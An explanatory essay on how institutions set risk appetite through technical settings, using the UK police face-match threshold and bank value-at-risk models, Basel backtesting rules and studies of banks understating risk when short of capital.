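# How institutions set the risk appetite of their AI systems, and how those choices can be seen

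## Risk appetite and the settings that express it

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organization is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The term comes from corporate and financial risk management, where the board decides, at least on paper, how much risk to accept, and managers keep within that amount. AI systems contain settings that amount to a risk appetite, whether or not anyone has written one down. For example, a fraud filter blocks payments above a certain score, and an AI agent may or may not have to ask before deleting files. Each setting accepts some of one harm in exchange for less of another, or for speed or money, but the people who choose it often regard it as a technical or commercial detail. Banks have used settings of this kind for about thirty years, often with bad results.

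### A face-match threshold

British police use software to help identify unknown suspects from pictures. An officer uploads a picture, perhaps from a shop camera, and the software compares it with some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and a setting called the face-match threshold sets the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on the officer's list of possible matches.

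The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 real custody images. In 3,513 searches the database held a photograph of the person sought, and in another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software listed in those was the wrong person.

| Threshold | Person sought is found | Wrong person listed, all searches | Wrong person listed, searches for Black women | Wrong person listed, searches for white men |
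|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

In a thousand searches of each kind, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more of the people sought, but 27 more searches list somebody who has nothing to do with the crime. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only 8 more people and adds 299 searches that list a wrong person. The extra identifications help victims and anyone an unidentified offender would have hurt next, while the false matches harm people whose custody photographs happen to resemble the offender. That harm is spread very unevenly, because a false match usually comes from the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced a wrong candidate about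 a hundred times as often as searches for white women. A stricter setting widens this ratio, which is about five to one at 0.70, but cuts false matches for every group.

These figures come from good-quality pictures, and the results also depend on who appears in the search pictures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates when the laboratory assumed an even mix of search pictures, and 9% when it assumed a mix that followed arrest numbers. The government also says that a replacement algorithm can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Better software can make the trade-off much less severe, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

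*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Its documents say the higher setting "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but harms "operational effectiveness". Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, a British Asian magazine, as the choice that best protected the public from people who could cause harm. Her argument is serious because missing an offender also causes harm, but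 its strength depends on how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, which the published figures don't show.

### Terms

The face-match threshold is a *risk parameter*, an adjustable setting that changes how much risk a system takes or reports. Some risk parameters change only the reported risk. For example, a bank's value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The bank can change this estimate without changing its positions by calculating it from a different period of past prices.

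A *risk limit* is a risk parameter that sets a ceiling on measured risk and should trigger action when breached. Most risk parameters are not limits. For example, a face-match threshold of 0.80 does not trigger action when wrong matches become common.

*Risk tolerance* is harder to define. Some writers treat it as another name for appetite, others as the variation an organization will accept around one objective. Hillson and Murray-Webster complain in *Using risk appetite and risk attitude to support appropriate risk taking* that even appetite has no commonly accepted definition. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, omits "tolerance" from its guide for banks and their supervisors, *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), and uses only "appetite" and "limits".

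An organization's *stated appetite* is what it declares. Its *implied appetite* is what an observer can infer from its settings and conduct. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But according to the government's summary, the software at its operational setting found the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that was possible. Compared with the laboratory's table, that figure suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and so a false-match rate of about 2.7% or more on the test pictures. In the same summary, the government states that it wants to remove bias from these algorithms entirely.

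The government can tolerate many false candidates and very few false arrests without hypocrisy, provided the checks between the two work. Its position is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every candidate, so a wrong face on a list need not lead to a wrong arrest. There is some reason to doubt these checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying a Guardian story on the police inspectorate's findings, reports that some investigators did not know a match needed further enquiries before they acted on it, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. However, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. To infer the appetite for wrongful arrest, an observer has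 to examine every step from score to arrest, not only the threshold.

Implied appetite describes what an organization accepts in practice, but it is weak evidence of what anyone there intended. Someone who sets a threshold without knowing its error rates, for example, did not intend those errors in any ordinary sense.

### Quiet choices

A choice about risk is quiet when nobody records it as a risk decision, when someone makes it below the level that answers for the loss, or when the organization inherits it as a default. Suppose an engineer relaxes a fraud filter because customers are complaining about blocked payments. The engineer logs the change as "reduce friction", and the extra fraud turns up months later in another department's accounts. CMSWire, a trade publication, lists everyday controls that companies already use to limit risk: caps on credit and discounts, approval rules for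 signing contracts, and requirements for granting access to computer systems. Managers well below the board run many of these, and the manager who approves an access right will seldom be the one who answers for a data breach. Defaults are even easier to miss, because a team can ship a product on one without ever discussing it. Much classification software, for example, picks the more probable of two labels unless someone changes the setting, which amounts to a threshold of one half and treats the two possible errors as equally serious.

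None of this requires secrecy or bad faith. Senior officers in the police chiefs' council knew what they were trading off in the 2024 reversal and wrote it down, but outsiders did not know. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing. The choice of the earlier setting may have received even less attention. Blakeman described the restored setting as "the original algorithm threshold", but neither the government's summary nor Wilding and Boffey's account gives a reason for that original figure, which seems to have been inherited.

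Publishing such a number is not difficult. The government's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* prints the threshold for each use of live cameras at the port of Holyhead, 0.64, in a column beside the count of alerts. (Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.64 there may be stricter or laxer than 0.80 in the database.)

### Who sets the appetite

On the official account, risk appetite is set from the top, so quiet choices should hardly arise. The Financial Stability Board starts with *risk capacity*, the most risk an institution can bear before it breaches capital and liquidity rules or its obligations to customers and others. Within that capacity, the board of directors approves a written statement of appetite, developed with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer. Those officers then divide the total into limits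 for business lines, legal entities and types of risk. A bank that could survive losing 10 billion might be willing to lose 4 billion in a bad year and allot 1 billion of that to its trading division. Managers compare actual exposure with the limits and report breaches upward, and auditors check that all this happens. COSO, an American committee whose risk management framework is meant for all kinds of organizations, similarly has the organization decide how much risk it will accept and then keep its units within those bounds.

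The Financial Stability Board's framework leaves out the models and systems that measure and add up the risks, though it does ask the chief risk officer to ensure the integrity of the measurements and auditors to assess them. This omission is important because a limit of 1 billion on a trading division's measured loss is only as reliable as the measure, and anyone who can change the measure can loosen the limit while the figure stays at 1 billion.

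A deeper objection is that the top-down picture is wrong about where appetite comes from. The accounting scholar Michael Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, counts an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite among the intellectual failures behind the financial crisis. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog review that quotes the essay at length, compares the conventional design to a thermostat, which measures against a fixed level and corrects any deviation. But organizations have no single acceptable level of risk. In the review's example, sales staff and auditors view the same risk differently, and the limit the organization actually observes emerges from their dealings with each other. Power therefore prefers to speak of "risk appetising", an activity in which people form and re-form ethics and incentives as they work. He also argues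 that compliance with detailed rules produces a great deal of paper and a feeling of comfort, but leaves little time for imagining what else could go wrong. Marshall et al. (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, criticize the metaphor itself, which they think invites uncritical acceptance once it dominates the way managers talk.

The police threshold fits Power's description fairly well. It came from a few weeks of argument between a national body worried about bias and local forces that wanted leads, rather than from a board choosing a tolerable rate of false matches.

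The best reply to Power is that if an organization's real appetite emerges from hundreds of settings and bargains, as he describes, a declared appetite is all the more useful. Without one, there is nothing to compare the real appetite with, and nobody has to explain the difference. The Financial Stability Board says something similar. It wants the statement to give directors, risk managers and auditors a basis to "debate and challenge management recommendations and decisions". It also wants institutions to check the view from the top against the view from lower in the organization, through means such as staff surveys and independent reviews. On this reading, the statement is useful as a standard for comparison even if it never caused anybody's behavior.

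This reply seems right, but only if the declared appetite is measured in the same units as the harm. The Financial Stability Board's quantitative measures are mostly earnings, capital and liquidity, with qualitative statements for matters such as reputation and misconduct. Nobody could check a face-match threshold against such a statement. They would need something like a maximum number of wrong candidates per thousand searches for each group. Power's point about comfort also still applies, because a board can approve a statement and then forget it. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors read board minutes for signs of rubber-stamping.

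The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, is the best-known American guidance on AI risk. It is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives, which is nearly what the Financial Stability Board means by appetite. NIST holds that tolerance depends on the context and the use, and that where no established guidelines exist, the organization should define a reasonable level for itself. This is sensible, since no single level could suit both a film recommender and a tool that reads X-rays. But if an organization never defines its tolerance, its thresholds and defaults will set one anyway.

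### Why compare AI with banks

Banks offer the best-documented comparison for AI, which does not yet have a similar record of its own. Since the 1990s, regulators have allowed large banks to calculate capital requirements with their own risk models, on condition that the banks regularly compare the models' estimates with actual results. These comparisons have left a long record of how much banks estimated they might lose and how much they actually lost. After serious failures, official investigators published internal emails and minutes that show who changed which setting and what reason they gave at the time. Supervisors also wrote detailed rules for model risk management, the policies and reviews meant to keep a bank from relying on a bad model.

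The comparison with banks is limited in two ways. First, bank losses are measured in money. A bank knows the size of a trading loss by the end of the day, and can add it to other losses and check the total against a limit. An hour in police custody because of a false match has no agreed monetary value, and the police may never learn that the match was false. Second, bank losses fall largely on the bank's shareholders and bonus pool, whereas a person whom the police wrongly question has no stake in the system and no say in its settings. Others do sometimes bear a bank's losses. Taxpayers rescued a number of banks in 2008, and the Financial Stability Board wrote its principles as part of an effort to stop large institutions from taking risks at other people's expense. Still, a bank has its own reason to find out that its settings are too loose, and it usually has figures that show this. An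 organization that deploys AI may have neither advantage, so setting its risk appetite well is probably harder than it is for a bank.

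## Value-at-risk and the choices inside it

Banks measure trading risk mainly with value-at-risk, or VaR. Let L be the loss on a portfolio over some period and c a confidence level such as 99%. VaR is the smallest amount x for which the probability that L exceeds x is at most 1 − c. A portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of $20 million should therefore lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how far losses exceed $20 million on those days.

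### From J.P. Morgan to the Basel rules

J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s. Each day its trading units reported how sensitive their positions were to several hundred prices and interest rates, and the bank combined the reports into a single figure. From 1990 that figure went into a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting in New York, and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. VaR limits also replaced a cumbersome set of limits on the face value of positions. When clients saw the system at a conference in 1993, some asked to buy it. In October 1994 the bank instead released the method for free under the name RiskMetrics, along with a daily file of volatilities and correlations. Little in it was technically new, but it made VaR widely known at a time when a run of large derivatives losses had made companies and regulators worry about market risk.

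The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from the main financial centers agree on common standards, was then deciding how much capital banks should hold against trading losses. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula. Banks objected that it was cruder than their own models, and in 1995 the committee agreed to let them use those models if supervisors approved. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the final terms. A bank must calculate VaR daily at 99% confidence, for a holding period of ten trading days, from at least one year of past prices. It must hold capital of at least three times its average VaR over the previous sixty business days, or the latest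 day's VaR if that is higher.

J.P. Morgan had used VaR to inform managers and support limits. Under the Basel rules, VaR also determined how much capital a position required, so a lower VaR now saved the bank money.

### A worked example

If a $1 billion portfolio has daily returns that follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation (volatility) of 1%, one standard deviation is $10 million. Losses exceed 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days and 2.326 on 1% of days, so the one-day VaR is $16.4 million at 95% and $23.3 million at 99%. Multiplying the 99% figure by the square root of ten gives a ten-day VaR of $73.6 million. If VaR has held steady for sixty days, the multiplier of three brings the capital requirement to about $221 million.

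Suppose the bank's risk staff instead estimate volatility from a calmer period and get 0.6%. The capital requirement is proportional to volatility, so it falls to about $132 million, even though the bank has not bought or sold anything. Alternatively, the bank can keep its $221 million of capital and run a portfolio of $1.67 billion.

Both estimates can be made in good faith. If a rough year with daily volatility of 1.28% is followed by a quiet one at 0.6%, volatility over the two years is 1.0%, because the average is taken over the squares. An analyst with two years of prices gets $221 million, an analyst with one year gets $132 million, and the 1996 rules allow either. If the rough year came last, the one-year window would give $282 million. A shorter window therefore lowers the estimate only after a calm spell, which is probably when a bank most wants to expand.

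### Values and estimates

Market data can be used to test the settings in this calculation that estimate how markets behave, but not the settings that express how much risk somebody is willing to accept. Where the data are consistent with a wide range of estimates, whoever picks one also decides, within that range, how much risk the bank may take.

| Setting changed in the example | Requirement (originally $221 million) | Kind of choice |
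|---|---|---|
| Confidence level of 95%, not 99% | $156 million | Value |
| Multiplier of 4, not 3 | $294 million | Value, plus an allowance for model error |
| Holding period of one day, not ten | $70 million | Part value, part estimate |
| History of one calm year, not two mixed years | $132 million | Estimate with a large effect |
| Fat-tailed returns, not normal ones | $251 million | Estimate |

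The Basel Committee fixed the confidence level, the holding period and the multiplier. Banks still chose the calculation method, the correlations and how much historical data to use beyond the one-year minimum. Regulators set the parameters that look like decisions about risk, but some of the technical-looking ones they left to banks affect the capital requirement just as much.

The confidence level is the most obvious value choice. At 95%, a bank expects a loss beyond its VaR about twelve times a year, and at 99% two or three times. The level also affects how accurate the estimate can be. CFA Institute's *Evaluation of Value at Risk Models Using Historical Data* (1997), a digest of a study by Hendricks, reports that all the methods he tried on simulated portfolios measured risk accurately at 95% but tended to understate it at 99%. Fat tails, meaning extreme days are more common than a bell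 curve implies, can produce this pattern. For the fat-tailed returns in the table (a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom), a calculation that assumes normal returns overstates VaR by 9% at the 95% level and understates it by 12% at the 99% level.

The multiplier adds a safety margin and compensates for flaws in the models. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, an article in the financial press, explains why even a perfectly measured VaR would be too little capital. Losses would exceed it in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once in four years, and many banks might run out of capital together. The committee added that models miss fat tails, sudden changes in volatility, trading within the day and exceptional events. Many banks called a multiplier of three too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The committee kept it as "appropriate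 and reasonable", but its overview includes no calculation of the number.

The holding period stands for the time a bank may be stuck with its positions. Setting it involves a factual question about how fast a market can absorb sales and a value judgment about how long a bank ought to be able to survive without selling. Multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten also assumes that one day's return has no bearing on the next. The variances of unrelated returns add up, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times its volatility. If losses tend to continue, with a correlation of only 0.1 between successive days, the ten-day figure should be about 9% higher. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version of these rules, replaces the single ten-day period with periods that range from 10 days for the share prices of large companies to 60 for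 the credit spreads of risky corporate bonds and 120 for the volatility of credit spreads.

Banks' discretion has probably mattered most in how they use historical data. In 1996, the Basel Committee recognized that a short window could give a very low measure of risk after a long stable period, while a long window responds slowly when markets change. It set a minimum of one year as a compromise. Analysts can also give recent days more weight. If each day counts for 94% as much as the day after it, about half the total weight falls on the latest eleven days. The committee ruled out such steep weighting for capital purposes by requiring an "effective" period of at least a year.

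A longer window doesn't help if the dangerous event has never happened in that market. GlobalCapital's *VAR* gives the example of the Thai baht, whose earlier volatility of 2–3% gave no sign of its devaluation in 1997. The article argues that banks should have looked at Mexico's devaluation in late 1994 and set their limits for a similar event. To do that, banks would have had to judge which past events were relevant, which they could not have determined from the baht's own prices.

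Banks also choose among three main methods of calculating VaR. The variance-covariance method, which RiskMetrics used, derives VaR from volatilities and correlations, as in the worked example. Historical simulation applies the price changes of past days to today's portfolio and ranks the resulting losses. Monte Carlo simulation does the same with thousands of random price changes from an assumed distribution. The choice matters most for options. Suppose a bank has sold options and protected itself against small market moves, but a move of m percent in either direction costs it $2 million times m². With normal returns and a daily volatility of 1%, its one-day 99% VaR is about $13 million. A simple variance-covariance calculation, which uses only the sensitivity to small moves, gives zero. Historical simulation captures the options' risk, but with 250 days of prices, its 99% figure depends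 on just the second or third worst day.

The choice of correlations can change the figure even more. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $10 million in each of four areas: interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. Its total VaR is $40 million if all four lose money together and $20 million if they are unrelated. In 1995 the committee wanted banks to use the plain sum. After banks asked for more flexibility, the final rules let them use their own correlation estimates, subject to supervisors' approval. The committee had a good reason to allow this, because credit for diversification rewards banks for spreading their risks. But the same document warns that correlations can change abruptly, and a bank that relies on low correlations can find itself short of capital when they rise. The current rules average the plain sum and the figure based on the bank's own correlations, which would make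 the total in this example $30 million.

Finally, somebody has to decide which risks to leave out of the model, which amounts to estimating them at zero. During the 2000s banks filled their trading books with credit products, many of them hard to sell. The Basel Committee acknowledged that VaR did not reflect the risk of these products. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) attributes much of the trading loss and borrowing that fed the financial crisis to gaps of this kind in the 1996 rules. The current rules reverse the default for risks that a bank lacks adequate data to model. The bank must hold capital against a stress scenario for each such risk, and if it has no scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

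To test how much such choices could change the result, the consultant Tanya Beder calculated eight common versions of VaR for three hypothetical portfolios in *VAR* (1995). The answers differed significantly for the same portfolio. Some of that spread was inevitable because the versions did not all measure the same thing. They used horizons of one day or two weeks and confidence levels of 95% or 99%. In the worked example, going from a one-day 95% VaR to a ten-day 99% VaR multiplies the figure by about 4.5, even with the same assumptions about the market.

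In 1997, Marshall and Siegel ran a comparison that avoids this objection. They gave software vendors the same portfolios, volatilities, correlations and RiskMetrics method, so every vendor should have produced the same value-at-risk figure. The standard deviation of the results, as a share of the median, was only about 1% for currency forwards, but 17% for bonds and 21% for interest rate swaps. The differences evidently came from undeclared choices that the vendors' programmers had made.

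### Losses beyond VaR

Suppose portfolio A is the $1 billion portfolio from the worked example. Portfolio B behaves exactly like A except on the worst 0.1% of days, about one day in four years, when it loses $500 million. A bank could build something like B by selling insurance against a rare market crash. Both portfolios have a one-day 99% VaR of $23.3 million, so any VaR limit that permits A also permits B. The insurance fees would make B more profitable than A in most years, so a trader who must stay within a VaR limit has a reason to prefer it.

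VaR can also mislead when a bank adds up the risks of its parts. Suppose a bank holds two unrelated loans of $100 million, each with a 0.7% chance of total loss over the period. Each loan alone has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of losing anything is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is 1.4%, so together they have a VaR of $100 million. A board that divides its total risk limit among separate desks could find that the bank is well over that limit even though every desk has stayed within its share.

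*Expected shortfall* addresses both problems. It is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 2.5% of days, so it reflects the size of extreme losses as well as their frequency. At 97.5% confidence, portfolio A has a one-day expected shortfall of $23.4 million, almost the same as its 99% VaR. Portfolio B's is $42 million. The two loans have an expected shortfall of $28 million each and $56 million together.

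After the crisis, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. According to the law firm Milbank's summary, *Basel Committee Undertaking Review of Bank Trading Book Capital*, the committee doubted that VaR could capture tail risk and preferred a measure that considers both the size and the likelihood of large losses. In 2013 the committee wrote that capital for trading had "proved insufficient to absorb losses". It published the revised framework in January 2016, though Basel standards bind banks only once national authorities adopt them.

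Estimating expected shortfall still requires data about the tail. Portfolio B's disaster does not occur in 78% of years, and a bank that simulated from one of those years would find no difference between A and B. So the second part of the reform may matter more than the first. The Basel Committee now requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the twelve months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, chosen from a record that goes back at least to 2007. A calm recent year no longer lowers the requirement as it did in the worked example. Banks keep some discretion because few have a record of every price back to 2007. They may use a reduced set of prices and rates for the stress period if it explains at least 75% of the variation in the full model and supervisors approve. A separate "output floor" limits how far internal models can lower a bank's total requirement.

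### Backtesting and its blind spot

Because banks had so much discretion over their VaR estimates, supervisors needed a way to check them. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) has each bank compare its daily VaR with its actual gain or loss. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an *exception*. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last twelve months, about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three.

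The count places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and a bad result raises the capital multiplier. The committee calculated the probability of each count for an accurate model and for models whose "99%" figure covers less than 99% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Accurate model | Really a 98% model | Really a 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
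| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model whose 99% figure is really a 98% figure has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still lands in the green zone about 44% of the time. This is the binomial probability of four or fewer exceptions in 250 days, with a 2% chance of an exception each day. Under a normal distribution, the 98% figure is about 12% lower than the 99% figure, which would cut the requirement in the worked example from $221 million to $195 million.

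A stricter cutoff doesn't solve this. If the yellow zone began at three exceptions, only 12% of models with 98% coverage would pass, but 46% of accurate models would fail. As with the face-match threshold, somebody has to decide which error is worse. The committee said openly that it uses three zones because no single cutoff keeps both errors low. A bank in the yellow zone normally faces a surcharge, but it may try to show that its model is sound and the exceptions were bad luck.

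More data would help identify bad models. Over four years, if the boundary were recalculated by the committee's own method, the 98% model would land in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But a bank could then run a bad model for years before anyone had grounds to object, and the oldest exceptions might come from a model it had since replaced.

The test also doesn't cover several of the earlier choices. It uses one-day figures, because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison, so it can't show whether scaling by the square root of ten is accurate. The formal count doesn't reflect the size of a loss, so portfolio B's $500 million loss counts as one exception, the same as a loss one dollar above VaR. The committee advised supervisors to worry more about large overshoots but didn't say how much more. The count also depends on how a bank defines "loss". If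 a bank includes fee income in its daily result, the fees can offset trading losses and hide exceptions. The committee therefore urged banks to run the test both on actual results and on the results they would have had if their positions had stayed unchanged overnight.

The surcharges remove most of the financial reward for small understatements. If supervisors impose them every time, the bank with the 98% model faces an average capital requirement of about $216 million, compared with $224 million for a bank with an accurate model. The surcharges are less effective against large understatements because the multiplier stops at four. A bank that reported half its true VaR would almost certainly land in the red zone, where its requirement would be four times the halved figure, or $147 million instead of $221 million. Once the multiplier reaches four, the main deterrent is the supervisor's power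 to stop the bank from using its model for capital purposes.

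## How incentives shift risk estimates in banks

A bank that underreports its risk lowers its capital requirement quickly, but faces a surcharge only after enough exceptions have built up. Suppose the bank in the worked example cuts its reported VaR by 20% without changing its positions. Over the next sixty business days, its capital requirement falls from $221 million to $177 million. With normal returns, losses exceed the reported figure on 3.1% of days instead of 1%. If the bank had no earlier exceptions, it has a 95% chance of still being in the green zone after one quarter, but only about a 10% chance after a full year. By then it can expect about eight exceptions, which raise the multiplier to 3.75 and bring the requirement back to $221 million. The bank would have held that amount all along if it had reported accurately, so it has had the use of the difference for most of a year with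 no penalty beyond extra scrutiny.

The delay is worth most to a bank that is short of capital, because issuing new shares is expensive just after a bank has lost money. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compare the bank's choice to that of an offender in the economics of crime, who weighs the gain against the chance and size of a penalty. Before any penalty arrives, markets may recover or the bank may raise capital on better terms, and the exceptions may never come. Begley and colleagues calculate from the VaR figures banks reported in 2008 that the average capital requirement was about $1.7 billion per bank, or roughly 4% of core capital and half of the year's dividends.

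Supervisors can audit the models, but audits cost money. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019) shows in a theoretical analysis that a national supervisor may even prefer to tolerate biased models when international authorities have set capital ratios that differ from the ones it would choose. *Banks Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022), which is also theoretical, suggests that recent regulatory changes may make banks' reports even less truthful.

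### Exceptions when capital is short

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They looked at exceptions, the days when losses exceed VaR, rather than at VaR because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in a hundred. They also allowed for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

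When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during the quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Equity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so this is roughly a fall from 6% of assets to 3.7%, a large fall for any one bank. Under simplifying assumptions, such a bank understated its VaR by an estimated 20% or so. Reported VaR also followed past market volatility less closely at banks with little equity. This hints that the banks used their discretion over volatility estimates, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

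Bad management could cause a bank both to lose capital and to have a poor risk model, without any strategy. To separate this explanation from strategic underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it reports accurately. A bank with four can expect to turn yellow anyway, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Model quality should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, but the incentive does. Banks with four to seven past exceptions averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, almost five times the average of 0.50 for banks with two or three.

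Part of that gap would exist without the incentive. Banks with four to seven exceptions in three quarters averaged 1.3 to 2.3 a quarter, and those with two or three averaged 0.7 to 1.0, so the groups would differ even if their models had not changed. The actual gap is wider at both ends, which fits the incentive. Begley and colleagues also repeated the test at other, arbitrary thresholds and found no meaningful effect. But they had only 24 observations in the yellow group, and exceptions cluster (UBS once had 25 in a quarter), so a few bad quarters could account for much of the difference.

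The larger weakness is that the results depend on the financial crisis. When Begley and colleagues leave out mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they can no longer distinguish the effect of equity from zero in their full analysis. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, banks overestimated their risk instead. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, while an accurate 99% model would have produced 0.63. If returns were normally distributed, VaR would have to be about 28% too high to produce so few exceptions.

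This caution is compatible with the incentive, because a bank with plenty of capital may care more about avoiding its supervisor's attention than about saving a little more capital. Models that adjust slowly would also produce it, without any intent to misstate risk. A model that relies on past prices overstates risk while volatility is falling and understates it when volatility jumps, as it did in 2007. The average of 1.52 exceptions a quarter from 2007 to 2009 is therefore poor evidence that banks understated risk strategically. But slow adjustment does not readily explain why banks with depleted equity had more exceptions than other banks in the same quarter. That pattern remains when Begley and colleagues exclude 2007, which gives banks time to update their models. Their study makes it likely that some banks understated risk in the crisis because they were short of capital, but it gives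 little reason to think that banks do so all the time.

### Choices inside the trading models

Exceptions show that a VaR figure was too low, but not which modelling choice caused this. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, a 2024 draft by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, records three such choices from the financial reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported about 10% more risk than those that used other methods. Banks that scaled up a one-day figure reported 13% more than those that calculated a ten-day figure directly, and banks that used more than the minimum one year of past prices reported 50% more than those that used the minimum.

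The 50% figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed the length of its data window during the study, so the comparison is almost entirely between different banks with different portfolios. The banks with longer windows also had about 38% more exceptions, though a more cautious estimate should produce fewer. Some of the 50% probably reflects larger trading books. The Monte Carlo result is smaller but more coherent, since banks that used the method also had fewer exceptions. None of the three choices had much effect on a bank's chance of a surcharge, so a bank could usually pick the less cautious option without penalty.

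According to the draft, banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice. This percentage also needs some caution, because the draft is inconsistent about which method of calculating the ten-day figure is conservative. The abstract of the accepted version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), gives no percentage and says only that less-capitalized banks "tend to" choose less conservative methods. It adds that banks with a softer simulation method had more actual market risk but reported less.

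Mariathasan and colleagues also counted 252 model changes that supervisors had approved and banks then disclosed. About 60% of the new models lowered capital requirements. That majority proves little, because banks that had overstated their risk for years had good reason to correct their models downward. Comparing banks is more informative. Those with low equity were 12 to 14% less likely to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to get a looser one approved. The need for supervisors' approval may therefore have restrained them, although the draft has no data on applications that supervisors rejected.

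### Two estimates for one borrower

Before 2007, banks faced a standard capital requirement on loans to companies, whatever the company's condition. The Basel II rules then allowed banks with approved models to base the requirement on their own estimate of the borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that it fails to meet its debts within a year. In Germany, 45 large banks applied to do this. They moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years the same bank's default estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

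*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to compare the estimates with what happened from 2008 to 2012.

| Loans of the 45 banks | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

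Banks' risk estimates were too low in every year, including the years of recovery, for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates. For other loans, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterward. The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan at once. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined capital requirements. That difference reduces the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by roughly an eighth.

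The overall effect on capital was larger because the worst errors were on the loans that looked safest. For the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. The capital formula is steepest in this range, so a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company.

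Lower requirements changed how much risk the banks took as well as how much they reported. Banks that adopted the model-based rules increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, especially to companies with low estimated default probabilities. Regulators had intended this, but those low estimates also turned out to be the least accurate.

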